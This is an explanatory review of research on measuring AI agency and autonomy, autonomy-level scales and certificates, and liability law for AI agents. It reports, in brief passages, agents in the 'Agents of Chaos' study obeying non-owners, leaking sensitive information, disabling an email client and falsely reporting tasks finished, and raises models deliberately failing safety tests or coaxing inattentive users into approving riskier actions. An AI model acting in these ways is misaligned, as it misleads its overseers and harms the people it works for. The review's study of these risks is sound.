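Both tests require someone to choose what to include. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unavoidable and that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. They begin with four conditions a system must meet to have agency, and argue that each one depends on such a choice.

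| Condition | What the observer must choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It is separate from its surroundings | Where to draw the boundary | A stick may belong to the person using it or to the surroundings |
| It is the source of its actions | Which causes to consider | A wall falls, but the energy came from a wrecking ball |
| It has a goal | Which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat stuck at 20°C could have the goal of setting 20°C |
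| It adapts to pursue the goal | Which changes count as adapting | A fixed rule responds to each input but never changes |

Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and leave a formal proof to later work. Their conclusion is also broader than their premises. They claim that there are "cases" in which the source of an action depends on the frame, and that "many" systems are adaptive in one frame and not in another. Such cases give researchers a reason to state the frame they use, but do not show that every judgment about agency would change with it. A person may well count as an agent, and a brick not, in every sensible frame.

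Agency requires all four conditions at once, so it may not depend on the frame even if each condition does. If every frame that satisfied one condition ruled out another, the system would not be an agent in any frame. The inference from the separate conditions to agency works if an observer can make the four choices independently. Abel and colleagues seem to assume this, but a proof would have to establish it.

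Abel and colleagues are least convincing when they describe the choices as arbitrary. The thermostat alone and the thermostat with its design process are frames that suit different questions. A homeowner who has just replaced the heater needs to know whether this thermostat will cope, while a manufacturer planning next year's model needs to know whether the design team will. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that usefulness could guide the choice, as Dennett proposed.

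Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame dependence would make agency a property of someone's perspective and not of the system. That does not quite follow, because a train's speed is also relative to a frame, yet two people who agree to measure it from the platform will get the same answer. Physicists also have a rule for converting speeds between frames, but researchers do not yet have one for agency.

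### Three orders of information processing

Kagan and colleagues instead classify systems by their internal workings. They define three orders, based on how a system turns an input *I* into a response *R*, with some random noise *ε*.

| Order | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | *R* = *αI* + *ε*, where *α* does not depend on the input | An ordinary resistor |
| With memory | *R* = *T*[*I*] + *ε*, where *T* is a fixed rule that can take past inputs into account | A memristor, whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has already received |
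| Self-modifying | *R*<sub>*t*</sub> = *T*<sub>*t*</sub>[*I*<sub>*t*</sub>] + *ε*<sub>*t*</sub>, and *T*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *G*(*T*<sub>*t*</sub>, *R*<sub>*t*</sub>) | A memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity |

In the third order, *G* is a rule that updates *T* after each response, so the system's own activity changes how it responds to the next input. Kagan and colleagues simulated an example of each order, fed each one a regular wave and plotted output against input. The reactive system traced fixed lines, the memristor repeated the same loop, and the self-adjusting memristor traced a loop that gradually drifted. An engineer could run this test on a device without opening it.

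They offer the third order as a necessary but not sufficient condition for agency. The self-adjusting memristor meets it without learning anything, and few people would call an electronic component an agent. The hierarchy can therefore rule systems out but cannot confirm that any system has agency. A spam filter that never changes after release would fail this criterion, while a feed that revises its estimates after each viewing, as many systems in van Otterlo's optimising class do, could meet it.

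The sorting is less objective than the equations suggest. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats as reactive but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch only on or off, as systems with memory. This is possibly because many thermostats switch on at one temperature and off at a higher one, so between the two their state depends on what happened earlier. Their simulated thermostat is even odder, because it switches at fixed times regardless of its input, more like a timer.

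They also put recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next, in the third order. But once trained, such a network normally applies a fixed rule to a changing internal state, and they put the ordinary memristor in the second order for that same reason. The same question arises for a frozen language model. Its parameters stay fixed, but the text of a conversation can change how it handles the next request. Whether to count that text as memory or as a change of rule is the kind of choice Abel and colleagues had in mind.

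### Measurements on language models

Most tests of AI agents measure success. Lassiter and Bent describe a common navigation score that multiplies success by the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. A robot that reaches its goal in 15 steps when the shortest route takes 10 scores 10/15, or 0.67. The score cannot show whether the robot navigated poorly or was partly pursuing something else.

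Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations by measuring how much of its capability a model uses. They subtract the result of random actions from the model's result, then divide by the gap between the result of random actions and what the model could achieve with full use of its abilities. Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high, the model's measured skills should allow 18 cm, and it builds one of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or 0.67. A weak model can still score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

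One study tested the parts of a task separately to find out what each model could do. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors of about 10 per cent. A model could improve its estimates by measuring each block several times. Most models estimated heights reasonably well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in a larger task, often because they took too few measurements. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat.

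Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Most fell clearly short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Those models are far behind current ones, so the method now matters more than the scores. Its weakness is that combining several steps may be a separate skill, and a model that lacked it would appear less goal-directed than it is.

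In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B model a series of grids to cross. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

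The model also tended to move towards and pick up keys that had no use. When the door was removed, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one of them containing a useless key, it collected the key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of those runs, compared with 76 per cent on the same grids without a key. One plausible reason for this tendency is that keys nearly always matter in the games and stories that a language model learns from. An evaluator who measured only whether the model reached the goal might never notice the tendency.

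Arghal and colleagues then trained small programs, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A move can be wrong on the real grid but right on an inaccurate map, and in that case the model lacks accurate information rather than a goal. Finding a map does not prove that the model uses it. To test that, researchers would have to alter the map and see whether the moves change.

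Behaviour alone may never be enough to establish a system's goals. Arghal and colleagues cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues that there is a limit to what observers can infer about those goals when the system's internal picture of the world differs from reality. They also warn that a system with bad goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, because doing so serves those goals.

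### What a regulator could use

The easiest properties to check are those that depend on a product's design. An inspector can find out from documents and a short trial whether a person approves each action, which tools the software can use and whether its effects are physical. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest matching safeguards to these properties. A system with little autonomy might need only periodic review, while a highly autonomous one might need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. They acknowledge that their scales still lack consistent measurements, so two inspectors could disagree about whether a product scores 3 or 4. They also see a case for reassessing products regularly, because a new tool can quickly change a product's profile.

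Goal-directedness would make a poor legal threshold even if it were easy to measure. Employers want software that keeps working at a difficult task, but Everitt and colleagues point out that excessive goal-directedness could lead an AI system to use unethical or unsafe means, such as committing fraud to make money. A limit on the score would therefore penalise diligence as well as ruthlessness. A developer could also stay under the limit by training the model to try less hard on the test.

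The formal tests are more promising for narrow questions. A regulator who suspects that a feed is changing its users' tastes for profit could order the company to retrain a small version in a simulation where tastes stay fixed, and compare the two policies. This would be much cheaper than testing a large language model for goals in general, but the result would depend on how realistic the simulated users were. The information-processing hierarchy is the least suitable, because a rule that exempted everything below the third order might exempt frozen language models that can already run software and spend money.

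Any rule based on these tests would have to specify the system under test, the outcomes that count and the experimental conditions. Otherwise, a developer could submit the frozen model without the training process that gave it its goals, and find that it does not adapt.

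## Five levels of autonomy for AI agents

Goal-directedness is hard to measure, but anyone watching an AI agent can see how often it turns to its user. In 2025, Feng and colleagues based a five-level scale on this, naming each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

### One request at five levels

To illustrate the scale, Feng and colleagues imagine a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022. The agent has the same model and tools at every level. It can operate a computer's graphical interface, browse the web, run code and write documents.

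At Level 1 the user is an operator who plans the work, and the agent does nothing without the user's approval. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, and summarises a report when the user presses a button. If the user opens a code editor to analyse data, the agent suggests how to finish the lines of code.

At Level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits directly before dividing up the work. In the example, the agent reads and summarises reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses the data. The user can take over the agent's share at any time, for instance if it starts inventing references.

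A Level 3 agent does most of the work but consults the user for their preferences and expertise, such as which parts of the literature deserve a closer look. A user who wants to leave the statistics until later has to tell the agent and wait for a revised plan. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over.

At Level 4 the user is an approver, who can specify in advance which actions need permission. The agent displays its plan without asking for comments and chooses the datasets itself. It contacts the user only if it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual document in bullet points and waits for a yes or no. A Level 3 agent might instead ask what kind of report the user wants.

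At Level 5 the agent delivers a finished report with code and charts. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off switch, but cannot otherwise intervene.

The levels differ clearly in what happens when the agent or the user comes across an article behind a paywall.

| Level | User's role | What happens at the paywall | Example from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user, who is doing the browsing, deals with it | Microsoft Copilot, an assistant |
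| 2 | Collaborator | The agent reports it, and the user decides whether to skip the article | OpenAI's Operator, which uses websites |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent asks for help if it needs the user's login | Gemini Deep Research, which writes reports |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks for a password if there is a login screen, and otherwise skips the article | Devin, which writes software |
| 5 | Observer | The agent finds a way round or changes its plan | The AI Scientist, which automates research |

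A higher level does not mean a better product. Someone practising a language, for example, learns little from an agent that does all the translation. Small errors can also build up at Level 5, where nobody corrects them. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and any mistake spoils the result, it will complete a 100-step task correctly only about 37 per cent of the time. Feng and colleagues see a case for Level 5 mainly in closed simulations, or where the material is so complex that a user would introduce errors.

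### A choice separate from capability

The example supports Feng and colleagues' main claim, that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. Some earlier schemes, including the autonomy scale in Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, link higher autonomy to more capable systems.

The distinction affects how companies judge danger. Some of their safety frameworks treat a model as riskier once it can complete certain tasks alone, such as earning money. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that earns money unaided with one that fails unless its user clicks "approve". Only the first would count as riskier under such a framework, although the two pose nearly the same risks.

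The claim is most convincing for capable agents, because a developer can always require the agent to stop and ask. A developer can also remove every such requirement from a weak agent, but the agent may then be useful only for a narrow task. A Level 3 agent also has to know when the user's opinion is worth having, and a Level 4 agent has to recognise which actions are consequential. The developer chooses the rule for consulting the user, but the agent's judgement partly determines how often it does so.

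### Approving without reading

Developers also cannot control how carefully users respond. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem at Level 4, and add that an agent with bad aims could exploit it by gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

Suppose an agent requests approval 200 times a day, and each request takes 30 seconds to read properly. Reading them all would take 100 minutes. A user with five minutes to spare can read ten of them. If a harmful request looks much like the others, the user has only a 5 per cent chance of reading it before approving it. If the agent could identify the ten most consequential actions and asked only about those, the user would have time to read every request.

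Feng and colleagues' levels describe an agent's design, so the level stays the same even if a user approves everything without reading it. In practice, though, the agent then works much as it would at Level 5.

How autonomously an agent acts depends partly on its users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20 per cent of the time, compared with over 40 per cent for those with 750 sessions.

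Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the figures cannot show whether anyone was watching during the other 91 per cent of turns. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

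Approval counts have the same weakness, because careful and careless approvals are recorded the same way. A developer could test whether users are paying attention by occasionally inserting a harmless but obviously wrong request and counting how many users approve it.

Some people may also not know what they are agreeing to. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Others hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

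An agent's level of autonomy is therefore still a choice, but the developer and the user share that choice. The developer sets the default and the range of options, and the user's habits determine how much supervision the agent actually gets.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent can operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. The certifier, which might be a nonprofit, a company or a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, would run its own tests. A developer who later added a tool that could edit a database would need to renew the certificate.

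Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent, which would help someone combining several agents. A group of only Level 1 agents would wait for orders, while a group of Level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer it.

Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it is at Level 5. If not, the evaluator repeats the tasks, first giving only approvals, then advice, then more involved help, until the agent succeeds. The kind of help it needed determines its level.

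This method reintroduces capability as a factor in an agent's level. Suppose the required success rate is 80 per cent, and neither of two agents ever stops to ask for anything. One succeeds 85 per cent of the time and gets Level 5. The other succeeds 60 per cent of the time alone and meets the required rate only when a person shares the work, so it gets Level 2. Both would run unattended after release, and the agent with the lower level would fail more often. If the evaluator raised the required rate to 90 per cent, the first agent would lose its Level 5 rating without any change in its behaviour.

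A certifier could test an agent's maximum autonomy by leaving its questions unanswered and recording what it does. An agent that sends payments without waiting for a reply is acting autonomously, whether or not the payments are correct. A Level 4 certificate would still not guarantee that users read what they approve.

### Knowing when to hand back control

Mirsky's six levels (0 to 5) depend more on the agent's own judgement. A robot vacuum cleaner is at Level 2 because it can clean a room by itself but needs a person to help it avoid new obstacles or restart after a pause. At Level 3, an agent can also decide when to return control to a person. A Level 4 agent works continuously within limits, though people can override it. A Level 5 agent needs no oversight.

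A developer can add an approval step to almost any agent, but cannot simply decide that an agent will recognise its own limits. A low level therefore means different things on the two scales. A person is closely involved in the work at Feng and colleagues' Level 2, whereas an agent at Mirsky's Level 2 may be working alone without realising that it needs a person, so it may require more supervision than one at Level 3.

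*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) applied Mirsky's scale to six agents. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine with unrestricted command-line access, an email account, a chat channel and a memory that lasted between conversations. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents fail.

The paper describes eleven cases of failure, including agents obeying people who were not their owners and disclosing sensitive information. One agent had no tool for deleting an email it was supposed to keep confidential, so it disabled its entire email client without properly checking that the information was gone. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not.

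Shapira and colleagues placed the agents at Level 2. The agents could send email and run commands by themselves, but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. They did refer some suspicious messages to their owners, and they resisted several attacks. Mirsky's definition does not specify how often an agent must hand back control correctly to reach Level 3, so another assessor might have placed them there. Mirsky co-wrote the paper, so the study does not show whether outsiders would apply the scale in the same way. The eleven cases do not show how common such failures are, because the researchers were looking for them.

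The agents rarely used the freedom they had. Their software prompted them every 30 minutes to look for work, and they could schedule tasks for themselves. Yet they usually asked for detailed instructions, and one did so even after a person had told it to act autonomously. Faults in the scheduling software may explain part of this, but the pattern continued after the researchers fixed their setup. No single level could describe these agents, which had very broad permission, little autonomy in practice and poor judgement about their limits.

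### Separate levels for capability and permission

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil that gives each system two levels.

| Level | Capability (C): what the system can do | Permission (A): what it may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns when a person or program calls it | Carry out a limited task when a person calls it |
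| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | Advise, while people act |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a set task | Act under supervision, with approval, a way to undo the action or another safeguard |
| 4 | Work out the steps towards an open-ended goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
| 5 | Run a whole operation and adapt to changes | Run an operation under policies that people set beforehand |

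A reviewer assesses capability first, and the system's permission level cannot be higher than its capability level. The reviewer then lowers the permission level until the risk is acceptable. If the system is still too risky at A1, the developers have to redesign it.

ExxonMobil has assigned levels to two systems already in use. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Each of its component agents is at C3, but together they can break a broad goal into steps, so the whole system is at C4. The company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is at C3 but may only give advice, which is A2, because nobody can undo the mistake if an engineer installs equipment of the wrong size deep in a well.

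With separate levels for capability and permission, the company can install a better model, which may raise the capability level, without changing the permission level. It can also reduce a system's permission after an accident without reassessing its capability.

The cap on permission is less convincing. Zheng and colleagues put isolated manufacturing systems at C1, which limits them to A1, where a person must call the system for each task. Under this rule, a simple machine that removes faulty parts from a conveyor belt could not run unattended, although it may have done so safely for years. The cap conflicts with Feng and colleagues' point that a fairly weak agent can work alone on a narrow task. Zheng and colleagues also say that a less capable system may receive more freedom if its scope is tightly limited, but their table does not allow this.

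They also conclude that the two systems show that the scheme manages risk effectively. The examples show that the scheme can describe a cautious decision. To show that it reduces risk, the company would have to compare errors or accidents with and without the scheme.

### Levels for tasks and actions

A hospital program may do many things that need different amounts of supervision. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, November 2026) therefore assigns a level to each combination of task and action within a particular workflow, not to the whole product. A single program could be at all five levels at once, as the examples below illustrate.

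| Level | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Provides information | Lists a drug's side effects |
| A1 | Gives advice | Recommends a dose |
| A2 | Acts after a person confirms | Prepares a prescription and sends it once the doctor agrees |
| A3 | Acts within limits, without confirmation in each case | Orders a routine repeat blood test |
| A4 | Manages care and adapts | Adjusts a patient's treatment over several months |

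The two most important boundaries are between A1 and A2, where the software begins to prepare actions that it can carry out, and between A2 and A3, where it stops needing a person's permission for each patient when it acts.

At A2 the permission must be explicit, informed and specific to the case. Requiring informed permission addresses rubber-stamping more directly than Feng and colleagues' definition does. A doctor who confirms a prescription without reading it has not given informed permission, so the workflow does not meet the conditions for A2, whatever the software's designers intended. Liu and Liu propose withdrawing or downgrading an action when the conditions that justify it no longer hold.

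The scale takes more work for a hospital to apply than a single label would. A product with 50 kinds of action might need 50 classifications, and some would change when the hospital reorganised its work. Liu and Liu acknowledge that this burden still needs to be evaluated. The level names could also cause mistakes, because A2 means advice only at ExxonMobil, but on the clinical scale it allows the software to act after confirmation.

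### Measuring autonomy in use

Anthropic's study also measured how long Claude Code ran before it stopped, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. These turns grew steadily across model releases, so improved capability was probably not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent with harder work. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

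Run length is an imperfect measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, so it would appear less autonomous even if the user did as much as before.

Claude also limited its own autonomy by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of cases). Mirsky's Level 3 requires similar behaviour, but Anthropic recognises that one cannot tell from the number of questions whether Claude asked them at the right moments.

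Anthropic analysed 998,481 actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Human involvement was lower on highly complex tasks, at 67 per cent, than on the simplest ones, at 87 per cent. Claude made these classifications without information about whether anyone reviewed the work later.

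In 2025 Cihon and colleagues proposed a different approach, estimating autonomy by inspecting an agent's code. Feng and colleagues consider this a useful first check because it takes few resources and nobody has to run a potentially dangerous agent. But it doesn't measure how the agent and user interact. An inspector might find that a program pauses before it sends an email, but not whether the user reads the email during the pause.

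### Measuring what agents can do

The time horizon, a well-known measure published by the nonprofit METR, describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, though many people mistake it for a measure of autonomy. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish such tasks in minutes, and the figure does not measure how long anyone would leave the model unsupervised.

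In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6, since succeeded by newer models, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, mainly because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

METR released an update in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe METR's tests as capability evaluations and warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did less well on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations,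 its staff considered none of them useful. This weakness matters for autonomy because an agent needs judgement to decide when to consult someone.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
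|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended heavily on the type of work. It was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

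OpenAI's figures mostly measure capability, because a task counts only if the agent succeeds. They also depend on researchers' choices. A researcher who steps in early prevents the agent from finishing unaided, even if it would have succeeded, and researchers may hand over only tasks that seem suitable.

OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the tasks in the 2–4 hour range in October, although METR had given an older model a time horizon of about 12 hours in March. METR's figure came from a fixed set of software tasks that models attempted alone, whereas OpenAI's agents worked on whatever its researchers needed. A time horizon is therefore a poor basis for a manager deciding how long to leave an agent alone.

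| Measure | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|
| Automatic approvals and interruptions | Autonomy in use |
| Run length | Autonomy in use, mixed with speed and task difficulty |
| Code inspection | Autonomy by design |
| Assisted evaluation | Autonomy and capability together |
| METR's time horizon | Capability |
| OpenAI's unaided completion rate | Mostly capability |

Anthropic compares its longest turns, of about 42 minutes, with METR's 50 per cent time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. It acknowledges that the two figures measure different things, but concludes that people give models less freedom than the models could handle. The comparison does not support this conclusion, because a model fails half the time on tasks at its 50 per cent horizon, and a user who checks its work more often may be acting sensibly.

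### Whether assessors would agree

A certificate is of little use if two assessors would give the same agent different levels. With its default settings, Claude Code is hard to place on Feng and colleagues' scale. It asks for approval before each action, which is a feature of Level 1, but it can plan the work itself, which is typical of Levels 3 and 4. An assessor who gave more weight to approvals would choose a lower level than one who gave more weight to planning.

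In the TrustX risk framework by Liu and colleagues, assessors assign an agent one of Feng and colleagues' levels. Level 5, unlike Level 4, automatically puts the agent in the highest risk tier. A company assessing its own agent could therefore avoid some controls by pointing to a rare situation in which the agent would ask for approval, to justify Level 4. Disagreements over the level would become more serious if a court used it to help decide who pays for harm.

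Researchers could test agreement by asking several people to classify the same agents independently. They could then calculate Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance. Suppose two assessors agree on 70 agents out of 100 and would have agreed on 40 by chance. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Feng and colleagues assigned their example products to levels themselves, using public releases and demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues leave differences between reviewers' judgements to future work, and Liu and Liu call for an independent evaluation of agreement on the clinical scale. A study of agreement should include many agents close to the boundaries where a wrong level would have consequences. In the TrustX framework, confusing Level 4 with Level 5 can change which controls an agent needs, but confusing Level 1 with Level 2 changes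 nothing because both count as low risk.

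## Liability when an AI agent acts

When an AI agent causes harm, three parties might have to pay: the developer who built it or its model, the deployer who put it to work, and the user who gave it the task. One company may fill two or all three of these roles. A user whom the agent rarely consults has little chance to prevent a mistake, which seems a good reason to shift responsibility to someone else. European lawmakers have argued about how much responsibility to shift since at least 2017, when they were thinking mainly of robots.

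### The European Parliament's 2017 resolution

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution that asked the European Commission to propose legislation, defines a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world without external control or influence. Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous a robot is, the less sense it makes to treat it as a simple tool of its manufacturer, owner or user. The existing rules covered harm that a particular person could have foreseen and avoided. A robot that learned from its own experience might cause harm that nobody could have foreseen, and the victim might then have nobody to sue.

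Parliament proposed that, in principle, the people ultimately responsible should be liable in proportion to the instructions they gave the robot and to its autonomy. The better a robot can learn, and the longer its training, the more responsibility its trainer should bear. Courts would also have to distinguish skills the robot gained through training from skills it taught itself.

Assigning a trainer more responsibility the longer they train a system works fairly well for a factory robot whose owner trains it on site, because the owner decides what it learns. But the length of training is a poor measure of responsibility. Under this rule, a developer that spent an extra month training an agent to refuse dangerous requests would bear more responsibility than one that did not. Reinforcement learning also makes it hard to separate self-taught skills from trained ones, because the system finds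 the skill by trial and error but the developer chooses the reward.

The resolution also suggested compulsory insurance, as for cars, with a fund for damage that no policy covers. It left open whether liability should be strict. Under strict liability, victims would have to prove the damage and its cause, but not that anyone was careless.

### Electronic persons

The resolution's most controversial paragraph asked the Commission to consider, among other options, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for making good any damage they cause. The resolution also said that, at least for the time being, a human had to be responsible.

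Supporters of legal personhood for machines could point out that companies are already legal persons, though they have no minds. A victim could sue a machine with a registered fund behind it, and would not have to find out which of a dozen suppliers had made the mistake. More than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics opposed the idea in a 2018 open letter, arguing among other things that it overestimated what robots could do. Ning and Ding (2026) describe another objection in *Beyond Tools and Persons*. Joanna Bryson and colleagues warned of "responsibility laundering", in which people use a machine's legal status to shield themselves.

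The objection about shielding is strong because a robot's fund may not cover the damages. Suppose a court awards €500,000 against a delivery robot whose fund contains €100,000. If only the robot is liable, the victim loses €400,000. If the owner has to pay the rest, the victim is no worse off, but the robot's legal status adds little that insurance could not provide. The resolution itself suggested that manufacturers and owners who paid into a fund might receive limited liability.

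The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in 2020 Parliament adopted another resolution stating that AI systems have no legal personality. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for EU legislation after incidents involving AI agents, some of them during testing. In the United States, Idaho and Utah have passed laws declaring that AI is not a legal person.

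### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Civil Code section 1714.46, enacted as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The section does not make anyone liable by itself. A plaintiff still has to prove negligence, meaning a lack of ordinary care, or have some other ground for suing. Defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and can present evidence that someone else was at fault. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available.

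Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent orders 10,000 chairs instead of 10, and the supplier sues. The company cannot defend itself by saying that the agent chose the number, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have expected such an error, or that the developer knew of the fault and did not disclose it. The court may therefore still hear much of the evidence about the agent's unpredictability, as evidence of whether the error was foreseeable. The argument that the error was unforeseeable will weaken as such errors become better known.

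AB 316 treats every level of autonomy alike, although its definition of AI, like the EU AI Act's, mentions that systems vary in autonomy.

### Software as a product in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage their defective products cause and counts software as a product, including software used over the internet. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

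When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. Manufacturers can usually escape liability if the defect probably did not exist when they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates that were within their control. If a robot mower learns to cut closer to the edge of a lawn and injures a neighbour, its manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that the mower kept its distance when new. The directive's preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes.

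Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This helps people who cannot examine a neural network themselves.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data. It excludes property that people use only professionally, and any data they use professionally, even if they also use it privately. Only individuals can claim, so the supplier of the chairs, a company that lost money on an order, would get nothing. Many of the mistakes an office agent is likely to make would fall outside the directive for the same reason.

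### Chatbots and agents in court

Jake Moffatt, the claimant in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers before flying to a grandmother's funeral. The chatbot wrongly indicated that Moffatt could apply for the reduction after the trip. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ruled that the airline owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages.

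*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024) quotes the tribunal's response to the airline, which had in effect suggested that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental development, because earlier law had focused on tools that people programmed in advance. The decision is also a limited precedent because the tribunal handles small claims, its decisions do not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. The airline was the only defendant, so the tribunal did not have to divide the loss between a deployer and a developer.

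In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant's lawsuit to proceed against Workday, a company whose software screens applications for employers. The judge held that Workday could count as the employers' agent under anti-discrimination law because they had allegedly delegated to it the task of rejecting candidates. "Agent" here referred to the company, in the older legal sense of someone who acts for another. The judge did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

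In March 2026 another federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that shops for its user. The judge found it likely that the agent had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Perplexity appealed. If the reasoning is upheld, a user's instruction alone will not protect a company whose agent enters a website against the owner's wishes.

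None of these rulings settled who pays when an agent does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, although experts say existing US law may not cover rogue agents. Members of Congress are drafting bills. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds gaps in the law, especially for developers of AI models.

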